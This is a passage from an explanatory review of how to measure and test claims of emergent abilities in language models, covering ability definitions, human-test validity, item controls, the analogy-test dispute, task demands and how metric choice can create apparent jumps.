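The figures are approximate, because two experts who independently reviewed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers were also generous about what counted as evidence of validity. For instance, they accepted a designer's argument that the tasks reflected what users want. The low rate of statistical testing is a particular problem for claims of emergence, because without an estimate of uncertainty readers cannot tell whether a small rise in score between two models is real or noise.

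### Abilities from human psychology

Defining addition is easy compared with deciding which broader abilities a model might have. Google DeepMind takes its list from research on people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose ten "cognitive faculties" for judging how close a system is to artificial general intelligence. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions
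- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks would stay private so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling. The resulting profile would give the percentage of people the system outperforms in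 each faculty.

So far this is a plan. The paper presents hypothetical profiles and reports large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Percentiles can also make steady improvement look like emergence. Suppose people's scores on a test are normally distributed, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Four models of increasing size score 60, 70, 80 and 90%. Their scores rise evenly, but their percentile ranks are roughly 0, 2, 50 and 98, which looks like a sudden leap. A team that uses percentiles to compare models with people should therefore plot the raw scores as well.

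Burnell and colleagues propose testing each system as a whole, including any built-in tools. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, just as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. To isolate the effect of scale, a team would have to give every model the same tools or none. Their framework also deliberately ignores how a system reaches its answers, so a high score could not show that a new internal organisation had emerged.

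### Abilities from patterns in the scores

Researchers can also do without a ready-made list and look for groups of tasks on which the same models do well. The usual method is factor analysis, which psychologists use on human test results. It explains many scores by a few hidden factors:

score on task i = L₁f₁ + L₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is a model's level on one factor. Each L, called a loading, indicates how strongly the task reflects that factor. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied the method to language models, found one factor common to every benchmark, and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for model size.

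Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, adds an equation in which size influences each factor:

f = w ln(N) + remainder

where N is the number of parameters and w is the strength of the influence. Kearns also converted the scores to correct for guessing and to allow for S-shaped growth, in which progress is slow near the bottom and top of the scale. The data were the 4,395 models' results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks.

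An ordinary factor analysis of the unconverted scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and rose with model size. The structured model produced three substantial factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest in tasks such as counting objects and parsing simple expressions, and began to rise in fairly small models. The second began to rise in larger models and was strongest in tasks that involve sarcasm or common-sense judgements about causes. The third appeared mostly in the largest models, in tasks that require tracking a changing situation over several steps.

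The results only partly support Kearns's conclusion that including size exposed the general factor as an illusion. A version with converted scores and no size term produced nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion alone seems to have been enough to break up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity. When Kearns used the factors to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis, the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns interpreted the factors after seeing which tasks grouped together, so those interpretations are also tentative.

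### Abilities from the demands of each item

Factors depend on which models are in the sample, so they can change whenever developers release new ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating test items instead of models. It introduces 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. For example, a question about where someone will look for an object that another person has secretly moved may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

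Test designers often make tests harder by lengthening the items, and the scale for length accounts for this. An item of ten easy sums that earns credit only when all ten are right is much harder than one sum, but it requires no more mathematical ability. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The ratings showed that some benchmarks test much more than their designers say. For instance, a civil service examination that is supposed to measure logical reasoning also relies considerably on most of the other abilities.

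To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues sort the items by their demand on that scale and leave out any item that rates higher on another. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(d − θ)))

where d is the demand, a is the steepness of the curve and θ is the ability. When d equals θ, the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, in its version with 405 billion parameters, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If a were 1, this model would get about 79% of level-3 items right and 33% of level-5 items. Its actual accuracy on the items used for this scale was 62%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if they repeated the level-5 items 500 times, accuracy would fall below 40% while the ability stayed at 4.3. An ability profile is the full set of 18 such values.

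They also trained a simple program to predict from an item's ratings whether a given model would get the item right. The table gives averages for 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Each figure is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. The comparison is with a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to make the same predictions from the text of the question.

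| Items to predict | From the demand ratings | From the question text |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings lose less accuracy on unfamiliar material, as one would expect if they reflect general demands. But they do not show that there are 18 separate abilities, because Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success nearly as well as the full set. Some estimates also rest on little data. The estimate for understanding other minds, for example, uses only about 300 items. These findings do not settle whether such profiles can forecast how larger models will perform.

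Using a language model to rate test items for language models may seem circular. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), who use the same method in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, say this problem is partly removed because the rater only applies criteria written by human experts. The rater could still underestimate a demand that most language models meet easily, so a team should have people rate a sample of its own items.

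### Do human tests work on machines?

DeepMind's faculties and many of the general scales take their names from human psychology, and some researchers object to using human tests on machines. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

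Their argument rests on how psychologists build a test. They write items for a particular population, try them on a sample of it and keep those that vary with the trait as the theory predicts. In another population, the same items may reflect something else. Before comparing two groups, researchers need evidence of measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues define as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

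Here X is the score, ξ is the true level of the trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. In words, test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of getting each score, whatever their group.

One item in a personality questionnaire asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", and is meant to reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. The item is therefore not a good measure of open-mindedness in GPT-4.

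This is good evidence against giving chatbots that questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence about abilities. Personality items have no right or wrong answers, and the 100 "respondents" were repeated runs of a single model.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that developers can study a published human intelligence test, work out the solution themselves and write it into a program, which then passes without any general ability. It therefore recommended using psychologists' methods to design new tests for AI instead of reusing the human ones.

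Defenders of human comparisons have some answers. Burnell and colleagues accept that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and keeping their tasks private would make it harder to prepare a program for the test. Because they ask only what a system accomplishes, they can say that it outperforms 90% of people on a set of tasks without assuming that it works as people do. They need more evidence to treat those tasks as a measure of "reasoning" and expect the result to carry over to other work. Prunty and colleagues argue that experts can, with great care, design tests valid for both people and machines, and that people could take suitable selections of the rated items.

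Choosing which human concepts to keep is still a matter of judgement. Zhou and colleagues wrote that working memory is not a very informative concept for AI systems. Yet Prunty and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on that earlier paper, included it among their 18 capabilities.

A similar three-way overlap, with slightly different people, connects the general scales to an August 2026 article in *Science* that questions the use of human likeness as a yardstick. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, reports the article's view that the old goal of imitating people still shapes discussion of general intelligence and "superintelligence". The article's proposed alternative is to ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it empowers people, and whether its use benefits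 society. Only the first question bears directly on a test of emergence, and it is a reason to report several abilities separately rather than rank models by how close they are to human level.

An emergence study can avoid much of this dispute by making no claim about human traits, but it still faces the problem of measurement invariance because it compares small models with large ones.

### When a score changes its meaning with scale

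Sühr and colleagues warn researchers not to assume measurement invariance, even between language models. MMLU, for example, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training in law could raise a model's average considerably, but few people would say it had increased the model's general intelligence. Kearns's factors suggest a similar problem when comparing models of different sizes. If different abilities develop at different sizes, a rising total on BIG-Bench Hard may reflect counting and parsing among small models and multi-step tracking among large ones.

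A hypothetical addition test has 100 sums, of which 40 are common in the training text and 60 never appear in it. Four models of the same design train on that text.

| Parameters | Familiar sums correct (of 40) | New sums correct (of 60) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| 10 billion | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| 100 billion | 40 | 45 | 85% |

The three smaller models only remember sums, which the definition of addition excludes, and only the largest can work out new ones. The rise in the total is therefore not the steady growth of one ability. Accuracy on the new sums alone goes from 0 to 75% after no rise at all, which meets the earlier rule for a jump (at least 50 points, after a rise of no more than 5). The total doesn't meet the rule, because it combines remembered and new sums and rises by 45 points after a rise of 15.

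Scores can also jump because the construct being measured changes. If small models can add but cannot follow the required answer format, a sudden rise in the score may only mean that larger models have learned the format. A difficulty that is unrelated to the construct, like this one, is called a task demand.

A team can look for a change of construct by comparing which items models of each size get wrong. A model that adds digit by digit should make more errors on 687 + 548 than on 345 + 212, which involves no carrying. A model that relies on memory should do worse on whichever sum is rarer in its training text. If errors follow rarity in small models and carrying in large ones, the team should plot the two kinds of item separately. This pattern would suggest a change of construct but not prove it, because a network might add by a method that doesn't involve carrying.

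This comparison fails for models that get every item wrong, where emergence studies most need it, because those models have no pattern of errors to examine. Sühr and colleagues had the same problem and dropped 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. A team can avoid this by including items easy enough for the smallest models to get some right, such as one-digit and two-digit sums. Zhou and colleagues' collection had too few such items for its weakest models, which they think is one reason those models' successes were harder to predict.

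## Building test items, controls and human comparisons

Once the team has defined the ability, someone has to write the items. Melanie Mitchell, one of the three Santa Fe Institute researchers who proposed the strict definition of emergence, published a guide to this work in 2026, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains the principles, mostly through research on babies and animals, whose thinking may also differ greatly from an adult human's. In short, she advises researchers to:

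1. beware of their own tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines
2. doubt every explanation, including their own, and run control experiments for the alternatives
3. vary the items to check that success carries over
4. find out how the system produces its answers
5. separate what a system can do from what a particular test lets it show
6. analyse errors and take negative results seriously

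### Writing items and listing the cheaper strategies

To illustrate the first principle, Mitchell shows photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all apparently smiling. The baby is probably happy, but in monkeys this expression signals terror, and the robot's motors are following a program. People who write test items can make a similar mistake if they assume that a model needs reasoning to answer a question because a person does. For every item, they should ask how something without the ability could still get it right.

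Suppose the team turns 687 + 548 into a multiple-choice item. If the options are 96, 412, 1,235 and 7,004, a model can find the answer by estimating the sum. It can also add only the last digits, because just one option ends in 5. A better set is 1,125, 1,135, 1,225 and 1,235. All four end in 5 and are close in size, and each wrong option comes from a different carrying mistake: 1,135 omits the carry into the hundreds, 1,225 omits the carry into the tens, and 1,125 omits both.

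Even this set is flawed, because dropping a carry always lowers the total, which makes the right answer the largest option. If every item followed this pattern, a model could score 100% by picking the largest number. Some items therefore need a wrong option that is too high, such as 1,335. Listing the strategies next to their controls makes missing controls easier to spot.

| Cheaper strategy | Control |
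|---|---|
| Remembering the sum | Compare common sums with sums that never appear in the training text |
| Judging by size | Use wrong options close to the right answer |
| Adding only the last digits | Give all options the same last digit |
| Adding each column without carrying | Include the result of dropped carries among the options |
| Picking the largest option | Vary the rank of the right answer |
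| Favouring one position in the list | Present every item in every order |

The last strategy matters in practice. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which just reordering the answer options in a benchmark such as MMLU could change the scores.

### Testing the alternatives

A control condition removes what a rival explanation depends on and keeps the rest of the test the same. Mitchell's main example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out answers to sums, told the time and identified composers. Observers suspected the trainer of cheating, but Hans succeeded without him, and in 1904 an official inquiry declared the horse's abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who did not know the answer, and blocked the horse's view of the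 questioner's face. Hans failed in both conditions. He had been watching for tiny changes in the questioner's expression that showed him when to stop tapping, and Pfungst could not suppress them even in himself. Cutting the first half of each Winograd sentence was the same kind of control.

One round of controls may not be enough. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill while one character pushed it up and, in another scene, a second character pushed it down. The infants mostly reached for the helper. The researchers had ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012 another team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants mostly chose the other character, and when the puppet bounced in both, infants chose each character about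 half the time. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new puppets might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such exchanges essential and thinks they are too rare in AI. In a joint study, opponents can shorten the process by adding to the list of simpler strategies before anyone tests a model.

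Tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires, also need controls. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *cognitive psychology for ai evaluation* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models a story about a bag of popcorn with a misleading label. A model that predicts that someone who has read only the label will believe it may be reasoning about beliefs, or it may be completing a familiar kind of story. The centre makes the same point with a toddler who, after the COVID-19 pandemic began, treated box-shaped objects as hand-sanitiser dispensers, which could reflect anything from a narrow habit to a general ability. A useful control changes one detail that should change the belief, for instance by making the bag transparent or having a friend reveal what is inside. Asking what is actually in the bag checks that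 the model has followed the story.

Controls can also mislead if they add difficulties of their own. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) asks researchers to account for the tested system's constraints, so that they neither overstate nor understate its abilities. The longest-running dispute about item variants involves both errors.

### The dispute over analogies

Analogical reasoning means finding a relation in one case and applying it to another. In a letter-string problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. Harder problems include one or more "generalisations", so the solver has to adapt the rule. For example, i i j j k k l l becomes i i j j k k m m. In a digit matrix, the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid. If the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 followed by a blank, the missing digit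 is 5.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave matrix and letter-string problems to a version of GPT-3 and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They designed the matrices from scratch so that GPT-3 could not have seen them. GPT-3 beat the average student on both tasks, although the best student solved every matrix. On matrices, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times the students' when it had to write the answer, and 6.27 times when it chose from a list. If the students had got 60% right in both formats, these ratios would put GPT-3 at about 74% and 90%. On letter strings, GPT-3's odds were 1.76 times the students'.

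Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. They called the ability emergent because nobody had trained the model for these tasks, not because they had found a sharp rise in performance with scale. The version they tested had also received extra training on computer code and human feedback, and earlier versions did well on only some of the tasks, so size was not the only likely cause of its success.

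The challenge to this conclusion used a method that *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had applied to a range of tasks, in which the tester keeps the reasoning the same but changes a familiar assumption. A model with a general procedure should do about as well as before, while one that relies on the familiar version should do worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rearranged between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each problem. For instance, if e and m are swapped and a b c d changes to a b c m, then i j k l should change to i j k e.

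They also moved the blank in the digit matrices, replaced the digits with symbols, and switched the order of the answers in a test where the taker chooses which of two stories is analogous to a third.

| Test | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, all alphabets | 75% | 35% | 45% |
| Digit matrices, blank in the last cell | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, blank in a random cell | 77% | 48% | 48% |
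| Matrices with symbols for digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | Not tested | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | Not tested | 72% |

GPT-3, which was available only for the letter strings, scored 49% on the simple ones. On these simple problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with altered alphabets and especially with symbols. The contrast was smaller on harder problems. With three generalisations, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%. The story test used only 18 stories, so the difference for GPT-4 amounts to five answers.

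Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets introduced a task demand. They argued that working with an unfamiliar alphabet requires converting letters into positions, which involves counting, and that language models were known to count badly. They tested GPT-4 on a fully scrambled alphabet with and without the ability to write and run code. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people. When it used code to look up each letter's position, it solved 40 of 60 problems involving neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 involving letters two places apart, and the researchers found no significant difference from people.

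This experiment does not isolate counting. The researchers let GPT-4 write out its reasoning when it had code, but told it to give only the answer when it didn't. They also set its output to be more random when it had code. The improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning as much as from the code. With only 120 problems, the lack of a significant difference between GPT-4 and people is also weak evidence that they performed equally well.

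Lewis and Mitchell argue that the problems do not require counting, only an understanding of "next" and "previous" in the alphabet shown. In a separate check, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. It evidently had the knowledge but often failed to use it in an analogy. Their best evidence comes from the matrices, because moving the blank barely affected people and has no obvious connection with counting. But moving the blank could still make the task harder for a model in another way. A model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, but it must go back to fill a blank anywhere else.

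Neither side's evidence supports its broadest claim. Lewis and Mitchell showed that these models' success depended on a familiar layout far more than people's did, a difference that wasn't visible in a single accuracy score. Webb and colleagues showed that failure on a variant doesn't prove that a model can't reason by analogy. The two sides also disagree about whether the construct includes handling an unfamiliar order. Settling that requires a definition rather than more data.

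Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, later extended the comparison to children in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024). They gave simple letter-string problems to adults, children aged seven to nine and four models, then repeated the problems with the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols.

| Group | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
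|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

A tester who used only the Latin alphabet would have ranked every model except Gemma above the children, but the children beat every model when the test used symbols.

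All these models are now old, and the best current ones have surpassed their results. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet problems, with 600 problems for each spacing.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
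| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5% with letters two places apart, so four of the five models beat them. GPT-5.4 got 89.3% of the neighbouring-letter problems right even at its lowest reasoning effort. GPT-4's failures are therefore no longer evidence of a limit on language models in general. But the new scores do not show why the ability improved, because the five models come from different companies and differ in much more than scale. Long and colleagues also used only one scrambled alphabet, so they cannot tell whether the models would do as well with others.

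### Learning from errors

The averages hide a weakness in one of the six kinds of problem, in which the solver must repair a sequence with a wrong letter, as when a b c w e becomes a b c d e. With letters two places apart, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these problems, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3%. GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 of the repair problems it attempted in 2024. Mitchell's sixth principle is to examine such failures, and the errors here suggest that the scoring may be partly responsible.

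Many letter-string problems have more than one reasonable answer. Suppose a d c b e changes to a b c d e, and the solver must change m j k l i. If the rule is "put the letters in order", the answer is i j k l m. If the rule is "swap the second and fourth letters", the answer is m l k j i, which also fits the example but is marked wrong. Webb and colleagues examined the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code and found that 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule. In an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell, 39% of people's errors did. On the repair problems with letters two places apart, all ten of GPT-4's errors were of this kind. Long and colleagues gave credit only for the intended answer, so some of the low scores in 2026 may reflect a different choice of rule rather than an inability to find one.

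A model's errors can also reflect its training. Mitchell cites a study that compared equivalent tasks and found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct output was less common text. In the addition test, a model that often picks 1,225 for 687 + 548 is probably adding columns and losing a carry, while one that picks all four options equally often is probably guessing. If the models in a family shift from guessing to carrying errors as they get larger, they are improving in a way that the accuracy score may not show.

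Mitchell's fourth principle is that correct answers need examining too. Many young children can recite numbers and count before they understand numbers as quantities, and developmental psychologists have devised many behavioural experiments to find out what a child's number words mean. Mitchell's group tried something similar with ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another. The researchers presented the grids to three models, including OpenAI's o3, as numbers that stood for colours, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong or unintended rule, often based on details such as the number codes. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its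 answer, but in this study the rules nearly always matched the models' grids.

Mitchell's sixth principle also covers negative results. When she was a student, she and a colleague designed an experiment to confirm their adviser's widely published hypothesis about genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution. The experiment did not confirm it, and they wrote a series of papers explaining why. The equivalent for an emergence study is to publish a curve that turned out to have no jump.

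### Testing people under comparable conditions

The disputed answers are one reason to test people even when a study makes no claim about human abilities. Webb and colleagues originally used their own intuition to decide which answers were correct. A pilot with people shows whether others agree. If people disagree about an item, it needs either new wording or a scoring rule that accepts both answers.

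Any claim that a model matches or beats people also depends on which people took the test. Lewis and Mitchell recruited participants online, and they did better than the students in the original study on simple letter strings with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's performance hardly changed between the two studies, so it compared less well with people in the second. Testing a sample of the general adult population, as Burnell and colleagues propose, would reduce this problem. Teams should also report the spread of human scores, because a model can score above the human average and still below many individuals.

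The conditions of the test matter as much as the sample:

- Instructions and practice. Lewis and Mitchell showed each participant a solved example, while the models received none. Stevenson and colleagues used nearly the same instructions for models and children, but gave the models a worked example and the people practice problems.
- Learning during the test. People remember earlier items. Stevenson and colleagues therefore included the earlier problems and answers in each new prompt, and found that models generally did worse without them.
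- Room to think. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to 10 tokens, so the models had no space to reason in writing. GPT-5.4 later worked on such problems for about 10 seconds each.
- Attention and motivation. Lewis and Mitchell paid people an extra dollar for each correct story problem and excluded those who failed attention checks. Without such precautions, a low human score may reflect boredom.
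- Choice of prompt. People usually see one version of the instructions, whereas researchers often try several prompts on a model and report the best. This favours the model, so it strengthens a finding that the model fell short of people and weakens a finding that it beat them.
- Order of options. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, researchers gave models the same text as their human participants, but repeated each three-option question six times to cover every possible order and averaged the scores.

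Testing people and models under identical conditions can be unfair. People can easily read Greek letters as unfamiliar shapes, but Stevenson and colleagues wrote out "alpha" and "beta" for the models because the models could list the alphabet in that form. The aim is to give people and models an equal chance to show the ability, and the team should record every difference it introduces to do this.

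### When the format hides the ability

Developmental psychologists call this the distinction between competence and performance, and it is the subject of Mitchell's fifth principle. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later researchers disagreed. An infant may know that the toy is there but forget to look for it, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to uncover it. In that case, memory and coordination are task demands that make the ability seem to develop later than it does.

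Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether the same thing happens as language models grow. They measured four abilities, each in a more demanding and a less demanding format.

| Ability | More demanding format | Less demanding format |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (digit matrices) | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers |
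| Reflective reasoning (problems with a tempting wrong answer) | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers |
| Word prediction | Find the correct word's probability after a prompt asking which word comes next | Find its probability directly after the passage |
| Judging grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | See which sentence the model gives a higher probability |

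The first two rows contrast production with forced choice. To produce the right answer, a model must usually give it a higher probability than anything else it might write, whereas in a forced choice the right answer only needs a higher probability than the other options. The last two rows contrast asking a model for a judgement with reading its probabilities. A model may give "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs", yet fail to understand a question about which sentence is correct.

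Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They called the difference in results between the two formats the demand gap. For the three abilities with right and wrong answers, they measured it in log odds, where an accuracy of p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). For word prediction, they used the difference in log probability.

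The gap generally shrank as models grew. The interaction between size and format was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. In the Pythia family, however, the gap between production and forced choice stayed roughly constant. On grammar, the gap hardly changed for Pythia or OLMo, whose models scored close to chance at every size when asked for a judgement.

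Training time had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on analogies and word prediction at ten checkpoints from a single training run. Both abilities appeared earlier in the less demanding format, and the interaction between training time and format was significant for both (p = 0.008 for analogies and p < 0.0001 for word prediction). In the word prediction test, the probability of the correct word soon levelled off at a high value when the researchers read it directly, but kept rising for longer when they asked the model for a prediction.

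An extra demand, such as a complicated answer format, can make steady growth look like a late jump. Suppose four models of increasing size can solve 20, 40, 60 and 80% of a set of problems, but follow the required format only 0, 2, 8 and 95% of the time. If following the format is independent of solving the problem, the expected score is the product of the two rates, which gives 0, 0.8, 4.8 and 76%.

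| Parameters | Can solve | Can follow the format | Score | Demand gap (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 20% | 0% | 0% | Infinite |
| 1 billion | 40% | 2% | 0.8% | 4.4 |
| 10 billion | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 3.4 |
| 100 billion | 80% | 95% | 76% | 0.2 |

The score rises by 4 points over one tenfold increase in parameters and by about 71 over the next, which counts as a jump under the earlier rule. But the underlying ability rises by 20 points each time. The table does show a real jump, but in how well the models follow the format. Whether the gap shrinks steadily also depends on the units. In log odds it shrinks throughout, as Hu and Frank's hypothesis predicts, while in percentage points it widens from 20 to 55 before falling to 4.

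### When the format is too generous

An easier format can create the opposite error by crediting a model with an ability it cannot use. In one of Hu and Frank's reflective reasoning problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. The small models slightly preferred correct answers to tempting ones, which earned them credit in the forced choice, but they had a much stronger preference for answers that were neither. Suppose a model gives $1.50 a probability of 2%, $3 a probability of 1% and some irrelevant answer 60%. It passes the forced choice but would write the correct answer only about one time in 50, so its small preference for $1.50 is hardly evidence of reflection.

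Simplifying a task can also remove part of the ability it is meant to test. Stevenson and colleagues tested whether models could name the letters before and after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well with Latin letters, Greek letters and symbols, although its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. A team that used the simpler task as a purer test of analogy would have missed this decline, because naming a neighbouring letter does not require finding a relation and applying it elsewhere.

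Hu and Frank do not recommend one format for every purpose. Reading probabilities is better for finding early signs of an ability in small models, while production is closer to what users encounter. Researchers studying emergence should run both on every model in the family and state in advance which claim each will support. If forced-choice scores improve steadily while production scores jump, the team can report that the models increasingly favoured the right answer before they could reliably write it, and then look for the task demand that interfered with production.

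## Choosing the metric, and how a metric can create a jump

Once the team has good items and a fair format, it still has to decide how to score the answers. When Wei and colleagues named emergent abilities, they warned that scoring long answers by exact match may make a series of small improvements look like a jump. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues developed this idea into a mathematical argument and tested it in three ways.

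### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The argument begins with the regular fall in loss as models grow. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token follows a power law:

loss = (N / c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss falls as N rises. Because the loss on a single token is −ln(p), the probability of the correct token is

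p = e^(−loss)

As the loss falls smoothly towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the researcher uses exact match. The model has to get every token right, so

exact match ≈ p^L

The researcher could instead count the wrong tokens, which on average number

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

This count is close to the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. The table compares the two metrics for an answer of five tokens.

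| Per-token probability (p) | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Each increase of 0.2 in p removes one wrong token, but it adds 3 percentage points to exact match when p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 14 points from 0.5 to 0.7, and 42 points from 0.7 to 0.9. A researcher who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that the first two models lacked the ability, although the second makes fewer errors than the first.

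The formula for exact match assumes that every token has the same chance of being right and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. For example, a model that misreads one of the numbers in a sum may get several digits wrong together. In the extreme case, a model with p = 0.7 gets all five tokens right 70% of the time and all five wrong 30% of the time. It averages 1.5 wrong tokens, the same as if its errors were independent, but its exact-match score is 0.70 instead of 0.17. Clustered errors therefore reduce the distortion. Researchers who can read a model's probabilities do not need either assumption, because they can multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens in a single answer, each calculated given the correct tokens before it.

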